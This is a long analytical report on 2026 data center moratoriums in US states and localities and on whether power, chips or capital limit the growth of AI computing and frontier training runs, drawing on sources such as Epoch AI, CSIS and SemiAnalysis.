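New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide pause on 14 July 2026, as Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report. Other states have promised similar measures, and the situation in early December is as follows:

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York (order) | no state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more, for up to a year | in force |
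| New York (bill) | one-year halt for sites of 20 MW or more, plus lasting rules | legislature has passed it, governor has yet to sign |
| Maine | no permits for large sites until November 2027 | governor vetoed it in April |
| Texas | pause on grid approvals | no public sign of an end |
| Texas | pause on state environmental permits | ended on 16 November |
| New Mexico | pause on new large sites until the state has rules | governor-elect has promised it for the first day in office |
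| Ohio | pause for projects that do not meet set conditions | governor-elect has promised it |
| Georgia | pause on all new construction | governor-elect supports it |
| United States | nationwide pause on construction | bill before Congress |

The New York bill goes well beyond the governor's order. It would require large data centers to pay for grid upgrades and for any rise in electricity prices that their demand causes, according to the National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. To set the charge for higher prices, regulators would need to estimate how much data centers raise them, and such estimates are already disputed in PJM. The bill would also require public hearings and, from around 2030, a minimum share of renewable power.

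Under the New York bill, the state would have 18 months to study the effects of data centers, but the pause would last only 12, so developers could apply for permits again before the study was finished. The bill exempts projects that have started construction. As of 2 December it was on its way to Governor Hochul, and many upstate residents and environmental groups were urging her to sign it, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

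Maine nearly enacted a data center moratorium before New York acted. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* explains that Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project with strong local support. A revised bill with that exemption could therefore succeed.

New Mexico's lawmakers have used the Maine bill as a model. Governor-elect Deb Haaland plans to order a pause immediately, and legislators have discussed making it last 18 months. One lawmaker drafting the permanent rules thinks the work could take 18 to 24 months. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that some requirements could also apply to existing sites. That could affect Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus near the Mexican border that will serve Oracle and OpenAI.

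Texas's pause on data center permits showed how weak a temporary order can be. Governor Greg Abbott imposed it in September, six weeks before an election. Watchdog groups then found that the state's environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information. Permits resumed before the grid operator had published its findings. Mesa (2026) notes in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that Hinojosa, Abbott's opponent, had predicted for months that he would lift the pause after the vote.

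Hinojosa takes office as governor of Texas on 19 January and has promised to stop data center approvals until the legislature passes new protections. These would include union labor and an end to nondisclosure agreements, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Republicans still control the state Senate, so the pause could last until the parties reach a deal or Hinojosa gives up some demands.

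Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the federal bill. In June, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a national pause. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the party is divided. President Trump, a strong supporter of the industry, could also veto the bill, so a national pause looks unlikely while he is in office.

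### Local pauses and the November votes

Cities and counties have acted faster than states. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had taken steps to pause construction. Most of these measures give officials time to write standards, but they vary greatly. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several that came before any developer had applied. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centers through 2031 because it was worried about its water supply.

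In November, voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 local referendums where counting was complete. The polling firm Redbud Consulting, which compiled the results for the AP, tracked 47 referendums in 12 states, 21 of them in Ohio. People organize referendums where opposition is already strong, so these places are not a random sample. Even so, council members elsewhere can see from such a lopsided result that approving a site carries a political risk.

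The effect on larger races is less clear. About a quarter of voters told the AP that data centers were crucial to their vote for Congress, far fewer than named the cost of living. Before the election, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that the issue consistently decided races. Candidates still acted as though it might, spending more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers. Of the 34 winning governors in the AP's count, 32 support tighter rules.

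Thomas calculates that the nine states with a pause in place or on the way have 158.6 GW of planned data centers, or 41% of the US total. That leaves about 230 GW planned in the other states, more than twice Ostrovsky's 100 GW projection for the end of the decade. Developers will never build most of the capacity in either group, since many plans are speculative. The pauses matter more if they affect the projects closest to completion. Texas alone accounts for nearly 30% of the US capacity due in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*.

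### Arguments for and against a pause

Supporters say that developers are rushing to build before states have rules. Carrie Hamblen, a New Mexico state senator, argues that companies want to get in "before they have to start playing by the rules". A state can also gain by waiting for better information before it commits, as can a company unsure about a new cluster. Sanders has the broader aim of slowing AI itself while the public considers its effects on jobs, privacy, children's mental health and human survival.

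Opponents of pausing data center construction point to lost tax revenue and construction work. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warns that host communities would also miss out on payments from technology companies. Trump has accused communities that block sites of choosing poverty. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objects that a blanket pause would give China the lead in AI. Brookings argues that states should regulate data centers rather than merely stop approving them.

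The argument about China is much stronger against a national pause than against a local one, since a developer turned away by one county can build in another. The argument for waiting depends on officials using the time to write rules. If the pause ends before the state has written any, it delays developers by a year and leaves residents no better protected. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, proposes to let projects proceed once they meet conditions such as bringing their own energy and paying all their utility costs. That would avoid much of the delay for developers willing to pay, if the state could check compliance quickly.

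### Lawsuits

Developers can challenge a pause in court, but US law gives governments considerable freedom to impose one. In the main precedent, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners demanded compensation because two moratoriums had kept them from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban does not automatically entitle owners to payment, though it suggested that judges should be skeptical of bans longer than a year. Under that reasoning, New York's one-year pauses would be fairly safe, while Independence County's pause of more than five years would be easier to challenge.

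Developers have a better chance of overturning the rejection of a particular site. A small township can rarely afford a long lawsuit against a company with billions of dollars at stake. In September 2025, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks, and the site became a campus of more than 1 GW for Oracle and OpenAI.

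Opponents also use the courts. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of about 2,100 acres in Prince William County for one of the world's largest planned data center complexes because the county had not given the public proper notice.

### Ireland, Singapore and the Netherlands

Earlier pauses on data centers abroad came mostly from governments and grid operators worried about electricity and land, rather than from a national backlash against AI.

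Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centers in the Dublin area from late 2021. Companies that already had contracts kept building and adding servers, so data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. In December 2025 the energy regulator set conditions under which new data centers could connect again. They have to provide generation or storage that matches their demand, and after a transition period they must cover 80% of their yearly use with additional Irish renewable power.

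Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and lifted the pause in 2022. Its first round of approvals after that awarded only about 80 MW, to four applicants chosen partly for efficiency. In 2024 it announced room for at least 300 MW more. Meanwhile, developers built hundreds of megawatts across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which had almost no data centers in 2021. The pause limited electricity use in Singapore but moved much of the growth to a neighbor whose grid relied heavily on coal and gas.

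In the Netherlands, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers for a year in 2019, then set limits on their location and growth. The national government halted the largest sites for nine months in 2022, then restricted them permanently to two areas in the north. Meta dropped plans for a 200 MW data center in Zeewolde that year after strong local and national opposition.

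In all three countries, the government replaced the pause with lasting conditions. American developers will probably face the same, especially in states where the new governor has already named the conditions. Ireland's experience suggests that a pause takes years to limit electricity use if it exempts projects with existing contracts. Developers can move between states more easily than companies could move out of Singapore, because crossing a state line doesn't bring new export controls or a foreign legal system.

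### Effects on frontier training

Public counts of halted projects do not record whether a site was meant for training, but most of the projects were probably too small to host the largest training runs. The 16 canceled projects counted by Relae averaged $4 billion each, which implies 90 to 290 MW of server power. Those counted by Data Center Watch averaged less than $2 billion, or 40 to 120 MW. By comparison, xAI's original Memphis site had 300 MW, and newer frontier campuses are several times larger. The halted projects could still have been used for inference or smaller experiments, and because these figures are averages, one or two of the sites could have been very large.

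Construction for frontier developers has continued. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which uses satellite images, reports that building starts fell in the third quarter and recovered in October. Three of the largest starts that month were for leading AI companies:

- 720 MW in West Virginia for Anthropic
- 461 MW in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, on the site that Saline Township had rejected
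- 450 MW in Abilene for Microsoft, while both Texas pauses were in force

At OpenAI's Abilene campus, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September, with about 618 MW of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. After the permit pause ended, one of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Companies that already have land, power and money seem to have faced little delay so far.

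Projects at an earlier stage could lose more. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research estimates that Hinojosa's victory puts about 13 GW in Texas at immediate risk. He expects sites with "power, permits and steel" to go ahead, and those with power but no state environmental permits to be delayed by 12 to 18 months. For a developer that can postpone buying its chips, the earlier estimate of $1.1–2.1 billion for a six-month delay implies that a delay of 12 to 18 months would lose roughly $2–6 billion per gigawatt. A developer facing that loss could offer a town far more than the $30 million a year Abilene expects, though money may not persuade people who dislike the industry or fear for their water.

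Johnson thinks Texas projects that have neither power nor permits will move to Louisiana or Oklahoma, or disappear. In a few earlier cases, though, companies stayed nearby after local opposition. Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. Within months it won approval for 15 more data centers in the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where it already had a large AI campus. In August 2025, Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the same site under county rules and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

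These cases are too few to show how often developers move, and neither Relae nor Data Center Watch publishes figures on what later happens to halted projects. Moving is harder for the largest sites, because few places can offer a gigawatt of power, a large gas pipeline and a willing local government. If more states adopt pauses at the same time, the other states will be able to demand more from developers, or may face the same opposition once the projects arrive.

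## Whether energy is the limit that binds today

Energy is the binding limit on the growth of AI computing only if slightly more of it would let developers build more and easing any other limit would not. Slow grid connections and local opposition have delayed some data centers, but these delays do not prove that energy is the binding limit. In 2026, American developers seem to be short of both chips and powered buildings to put them in, while Chinese developers are mainly short of chips.

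### What each shortage would look like

A working cluster needs chips, a building with power, and money to pay for both. A shortage of each would leave different signs:

| Sign | If power is short | If chips are short | If money is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused equipment | chips wait for powered buildings | powered buildings wait for chips | little, because companies order less |
| Prices | buyers pay far above cost for powered sites | buyers pay far above cost for chips | lenders charge more or refuse |
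| Largest sites | growth slows while finished buildings wait for power | growth slows while finished buildings wait for chips | growth slows because companies drop projects early |

A shortage of chips can be hard to tell apart from a shortage of power. The hourly price of renting a chip covers both the chip and its power, so it rises in either shortage. Companies also order chips to match the data centers they expect to have, so chips and power can run short at the same time. Which one looks scarce in a given month may depend on which delivery was late.

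### Idle chips

The best-known report of idle chips comes from Microsoft. According to Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, Nadella said in 2025 that the company was now better described as short of power than short of chips. Extra chips would sit unused without buildings that had power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes the same claim about the largest cloud companies.

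Neither gives the number of idle chips. Nadella was also talking about buildings ready for chips, and slow construction can make those scarce even where the grid has spare power.

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, measured by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. These figures assume a delay instead of measuring one, and in a market that triples every year, even a normal delay leaves millions of chips uninstalled. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware working, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. A worsening power shortage would have made this take longer, but CoreWeave is only one company.

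Estimates of the world's total AI power capacity can't show whether energy is the binding limit today either. Epoch AI calculates them from chip sales, so they would be the same even if many of the chips had no power.

### What buyers pay for chips, power and capital

Some AI companies have agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour to rent an H100, even though the chip should lose value as better ones arrive. Patel calculates that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Computing is clearly scarce, but Patel blames both limited chip production and the time it takes to deploy chips. He also says that some cloud companies had less computing to sell than they had promised because their data centers were late.

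Developers pay a large premium to get power sooner. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, says its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants but not chips, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building with grid power. At the rental prices used earlier, the extra $8–10 billion pays off only if the site opens roughly nine months to a year sooner. Not all of the extra cost is a premium for power, since generators for a 1 GW site cost about $3 billion by the earlier estimate.

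Buyers also pay far more for chips than the chips cost to make. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit accounts for 29% of AI data center spending. For a $35 billion, one-gigawatt site, that is about $10 billion, roughly the same as Crusoe's extra cost. Part of Nvidia's profit comes from a lack of strong competitors and would remain even if more chips were available, so neither premium shows that the other shortage is unimportant.

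Money has sometimes been the limit for some companies. Patel says suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, then agreed after it raised more money. An August 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. But another, from June, found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on lenders and investors, whose willingness to fund it can change much faster than utilities can build power lines.

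### Tracking the largest sites

Epoch AI's site records are a more direct test because they rely on physical evidence instead of chip sales. Its researchers look for large projects in company announcements, permits and satellite images. If they know which chips a site uses and how many, they multiply the number of chips by the power each chip's server needs. Otherwise, they usually estimate the power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

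In September the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It has since grown to 99 sites, which can supply 15.7 GW to their computing equipment and draw up to 20.4 GW in total, according to Epoch AI. The remaining chips could be in smaller data centers or in warehouses, but the database doesn't show which. Its coverage is much better for the largest sites, which matter most for training.

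The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted a line to ten successive records for computing speed and found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of the speed record to the power record has therefore grown 1.4-fold a year, which matches the usual yearly improvement in chip efficiency. The growth rate for computing speed is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

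The largest sites showed no slowdown up to mid-2026, but in June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. By November, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1.1–1.2 million H100s, less than the 1.4 million xAI was aiming for this year and the roughly 1.5 million that the trend implies for early December.

Epoch AI expects a return to trend when two very large sites open in late 2027 and early 2028. The larger, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That would be below the trend line, which reaches about 5 million by then, and near the bottom of its margin of error.

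Power growth also looks slower. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028. If the current record of 1,037 MW kept doubling every ten months, a site would reach that size by about October 2027.

We would expect a year without much larger sites if power were the limit, but a chip shortage could also cause this pause, and so could chance, because each record depends on a single campus's construction schedule. Other sites are also catching up with the leader. In November, three campuses each had more than 800 MW for computing equipment.

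### How long a gigawatt takes

For each site, Epoch AI dates the start of construction, the first sign of operation, and when the whole facility can draw 1 GW. By default it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The dates are therefore approximate, especially where new satellite images are rare.

Crews began clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The first building was running 16 months later, and the whole campus probably passed 1 GW around 1 November 2026, after 29 months. Amazon began building a site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as work began at Abilene. Cleanview estimates that the Indiana site passed 1 GW in March 2026, almost eight months before Abilene.

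New Carlisle uses grid power, while Abilene has its own gas plant to avoid depending entirely on the grid. The grid can evidently supply power quickly enough where a utility has capacity, so a power shortage in one region need not limit a developer that can build elsewhere.

### Stargate against its plans

Abilene is the first site in Stargate, the $500 billion data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found construction or land clearing at all seven US sites in April, with more than 9 GW planned in total. Only Abilene was operating, at 0.3 GW, which Epoch AI had corrected from 0.6 GW.

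The table compares the latest estimates with earlier targets from OpenAI, its partners, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Main power source | Earlier target | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | on-site gas and grid | complete by mid-2026 | complete around November 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | grid | operating in 2026 | no date |
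| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | on-site | up to 1.5 GW with Lordstown by about March 2027 | complete in late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | on-site gas | first delivery in early 2027 | complete in 2028, or first power in 2029 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | on-site gas | first building in late 2026 | complete in late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | grid | – | complete in late 2028 |
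| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | grid | – | complete in late 2028 |

Abilene finished about four months late, and a lack of electricity was probably not the main reason. In satellite images, the gas plant looked complete by late March and the main substation by late July, while crews were still fitting out four of the eight buildings. But images can't show whether the equipment works reliably, and Cleanview cites a report by The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment had shut down the site for days at a time during its first winter.

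In New Mexico, energy is the obstacle. The developers first planned two gas plants that would each emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter permit. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas, and in March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May, federal regulators began a full review of the route.

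Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, now expect the New Mexico site to get its first power in 2029. In November, Epoch AI still projected that the site would be completed in 2028, and in June, Oracle said it would begin deliveries in the first half of 2027. If the 2029 date is right, a missing pipeline has delayed almost a quarter of Stargate's planned US capacity by about two years.

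OpenAI also dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft took over the capacity, so total planned power use did not fall.

### Are half of new data centers late?

Sightline Climate (2026), a research company that tracks 777 data center projects of more than 50 MW, expected 30–50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 not to open by the end of the year. Many news reports in 2026 drew on its data to say that half of the year's data centers would be late or canceled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that at least 16 GW was due and that up to 11 GW of it showed no sign of construction in February. Since a large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, most of that 11 GW was very unlikely to open on time.

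Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that 26% of the projects due in 2025 were late, but that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations in all. Sightline blames the delays on power, equipment shortages and local opposition, but doesn't say how much delay each caused. A quarter of the projects due in 2026 had not disclosed a power source. They may not have had one, or their developers may never have seriously intended to build them.

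SemiAnalysis thinks the second explanation is far more common. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that over six months their forecast for capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that those companies and others rent. They say two of those companies alone had more capacity under construction than the 5 GW Sightline found in the whole country. They think Sightline's list is full of sites announced by inexperienced developers that no careful analyst would have expected to open in 2026.

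They also describe real delays, with various causes:

- In New Jersey, late deliveries and slow installation of equipment turned a planned four-month job for the cloud company Nebius into one of 10 or 11 months.
- In Denton, Texas, the developer Core Scientific blamed permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia servers.
- In New Mexico, Stargate has no gas pipeline.

Only the last example is clearly a shortage of energy. The examples are too few to estimate how often power is the cause, and SemiAnalysis chose them to illustrate its categories. The stability of its forecast is good evidence against a sudden wave of cancellations. It is much weaker evidence that power does not limit construction, because a forecast that already allows for slow grid connections will not change when they turn out to be slow.

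### Competing claims about the main limit

Some of the disagreement over what limits AI computing comes from talking about different places and years:

| Claim made by | Date | Place | Period | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2025 | United States | 2025 and the next few years | electricity |
| Nadella | 2025 | Microsoft | 2025 | powered buildings |
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | United States | until 2030 | willingness to invest |
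| Patel | March 2026 | worldwide | 2026 | chips and time to deploy them |
| Patel | March 2026 | worldwide | by 2030 | machines for making chips |

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites by how soon they can get power, care much less about its price, and face waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia. This shows that power is the main limit on where they build, but not that more power would let them build more in total, since they might then run out of chips.

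Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power will delay construction by months, not years. The earlier cost figures suggest that AI companies can afford to pay extra for electricity. Epoch AI assumes that American AI will need 100 GW by 2030 and expects gas, solar and flexible demand to meet that need.

CSIS and Epoch AI disagree most clearly about spare capacity. CSIS says the country has effectively none. Nominal generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of that growth came from wind and solar. Grid planners count wind at only 34% of its nominal capacity and solar at 13%. After adjusting for this, CSIS finds that capacity has stagnated or even fallen. Epoch AI says there is plenty of spare capacity most of the time.

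CSIS and Epoch AI can both be right, because CSIS counts the power the grid can supply in its busiest hours and Epoch AI counts what it could supply the rest of the time. Data centers can use that off-peak power only through flexible-load agreements. These are still rare, so CSIS's count describes the present better, while Epoch AI's describes what the country could do within a few years.

Epoch AI's estimate for gas is less reassuring for the United States because it covers the whole world. It adds up the planned output of two turbine manufacturers and gets more than 200 GW by 2030. American customers provided 20–40% of the manufacturers' revenue in 2024. If they got the same share of the turbines, they would have 40–80 GW. Planners would count about 80% of that as reliable, and other industries want some of it. Epoch AI replies that AI companies could outbid other buyers. Epoch AI's claim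 about months fits Abilene but not New Mexico.

Patel agrees that the United States can solve its power problem. He expects chip production to become the tightest limit by 2030, because the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. He expects this partly because companies are already securing power for later years. Google's planned capital spending of $180 billion for 2026, for example, includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. If those turbines arrive on time but chip factories expand late, chips will become the binding limit even if power was binding in 2025.

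### China has power but lacks chips

China is a useful comparison because its developers have plenty of power. Fortune (2025) reports that Ma toured the country's AI centers in 2025 and found that "people treated energy availability as a given". If electricity were the main limit everywhere, the largest Chinese sites should be at least as powerful as the American ones.

They are much weaker. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 18% as much power for computing equipment as Colossus 2, but only 7% of the computing speed. The table compares Abilene with Horinger and another site in Inner Mongolia, using estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

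| Site | Power for computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Capital cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | $31,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 | $68,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | $79,000 |

With Huawei's current chips, matching Abilene would take about 2.1 GW and $80 billion. China could find the power, but Huawei can't make enough chips, partly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets almost three times as much computing from each gigabyte, and should get nine times as much by 2028. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's total computing output at about 200 times Huawei's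 now and 100 times in 2028.

Only about 76% of server racks in the Horinger district are reportedly occupied. Low demand could explain some of the empty racks, but a lack of electricity seems an unlikely cause.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028. Relaxing the limit on chips would therefore expand what China can build much more than adding another power plant in Inner Mongolia, which would change little.

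Chinese companies are still planning much larger sites. DeepSeek's planned data center in Ulanqab would need about 1 GW and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push* reports that the schedule depends on Huawei, whose chips DeepSeek will use mainly for inference.

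The comparison shows that building the largest clusters takes more than ample power, but it can't show that power is unimportant in the United States, where companies can buy far better chips.

### Why a limit on total power need not limit the largest run

Even if power did cap total AI computing, the largest training run could keep growing for some time, because it uses such a small share of that total. The Grok 4-sized run worked out earlier needs a peak of 285 MW, about 1% of the 30 GW that AI data centers had worldwide at the end of 2025. If that capacity stayed at 30 GW while the power needed for the largest run kept doubling every year, the run would take more than three years to reach a tenth of it.

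Frontier developers also have room to take over computing capacity that others use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier groups at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

The rest can move to new users or uses in several ways. Many cloud contracts last between six months and three years, and when one ends, a frontier developer can outbid the previous customer. A competitor may rent out a whole site, as xAI did when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Google and Meta can reassign chips they own. A developer can also take chips from its own experiments, since final training runs seem to account for only about a tenth of research spending.

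The room for such shifts is limited. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry.

Taking over chips in many places also doesn't create one large site. Unless a developer spreads a run across several campuses, the size of the largest campus matters more than the world total. At 35% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, almost seven times the compute used for Grok 4. If the compute used for the largest run quadrupled each year, it would have grown by about that much since July 2025. A single site can still support a run on the recent trend, but only if the developer uses the whole site for training.

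Developers may also need their computing to serve customers. In March, Patel calculated that if Anthropic added $60 billion in annual revenue, it would need about four more gigawatts just for inference. When demand grows that quickly, a developer may earn more by shifting computing from training to inference than by doing the reverse. It could then choose a smaller training run even though it has enough power for a larger one.

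## Forecasts of training runs under power limits

If training compute keeps growing at its recent pace, the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, according to the most detailed forecast. The largest data centers today have a little over 1 GW. Several forecasters expect power to be the first limit developers reach, but most of their figures describe how much power developers will want if trends continue, and few describe how much developers could get.

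### Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep quadrupling each year through 2030, which would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the power such a run would need by scaling up from the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needed 27 MW for 16,000 H100s.

1. The 2030 run takes 5,000 times as much compute.
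2. Chips become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic doubles that, and the run lasts three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
3. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power of Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 GW.

Epoch AI then estimated supply. From utilities' growth plans and announced projects, it judged that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030. For a run spread over several US sites, it reasoned as follows:

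1. US data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030.
2. Ordinary computing would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI.
3. The largest AI company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives 8 GW.

Because the growth rates are uncertain, Epoch AI widened the 8 GW to a range of 2 to 45 GW. It made similar estimates for the other limits:

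| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chips, because its ranges for power were the lowest. Its conclusion that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is probably feasible relies on the middle of a very wide range. At the low end, even a run across several sites would reach only a tenth of that. On the other hand, Epoch AI counted only the power plants that utilities and analysts already expected.

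### Extrapolating demand

The 2025 forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI covers only demand. It starts from around 100 MW in early 2025 and divides the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and run length. Compute grows 3.6- to 4.9-fold a year, efficiency 33–52% and run length 10–20%. Random draws from these ranges gave growth in power of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, and 4–16 GW in 2030. (Five years of growth from exactly 100 MW would give 5–20 GW, so the fitted starting point seems to be nearer 80 MW.)

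Most of these results exceed the historical growth rate because the forecast assumes that runs can't keep getting longer as quickly as before. Epoch AI warns in its summary that this much growth in power may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end.

A simpler method is to extend the growth trend in AI supercomputers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The power needs of these systems doubled about every 13 months. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's, needed 300 MW. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW and 2 million chips costing $200 billion. Pilz and colleagues thought developers could probably get the chips and the money. They doubted that one site could get 9 GW, which is more than any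 existing industrial facility uses, and expected companies to spread training runs over several sites.

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* estimates the power needed for all generative AI in the United States, rather than for a single training run. Its model converts investment into chips and chips into power. In its three scenarios, the investment surge that began in 2023 lasts two years, as in the dot-com boom; five, as with personal computers; or at least eight, as in the Second Industrial Revolution. In the longest scenario, the industry installs the equivalent of 159 million H100s in 2030, each needing 249 watts, down from 1,400 in 2024. That adds 39 GW and brings the total to 84 GW after older chips retire. CSIS concluded that money and chip production could keep up, and that electricity was the most serious obstacle.

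### Forecasts that allow for bottlenecks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews other researchers' forecasts and concludes that energy, chip and data supplies could support a 125-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs by 2030. It also states that growth could continue at current rates until around 2030, which it calculates would mean a 3,000-fold increase. At fivefold growth a year, a 125-fold increase takes three years and a 3,000-fold increase takes five, so the two figures are consistent only if they start from different dates. Starting from Grok 4, a 125-fold increase would give about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third of Epoch AI's figure.

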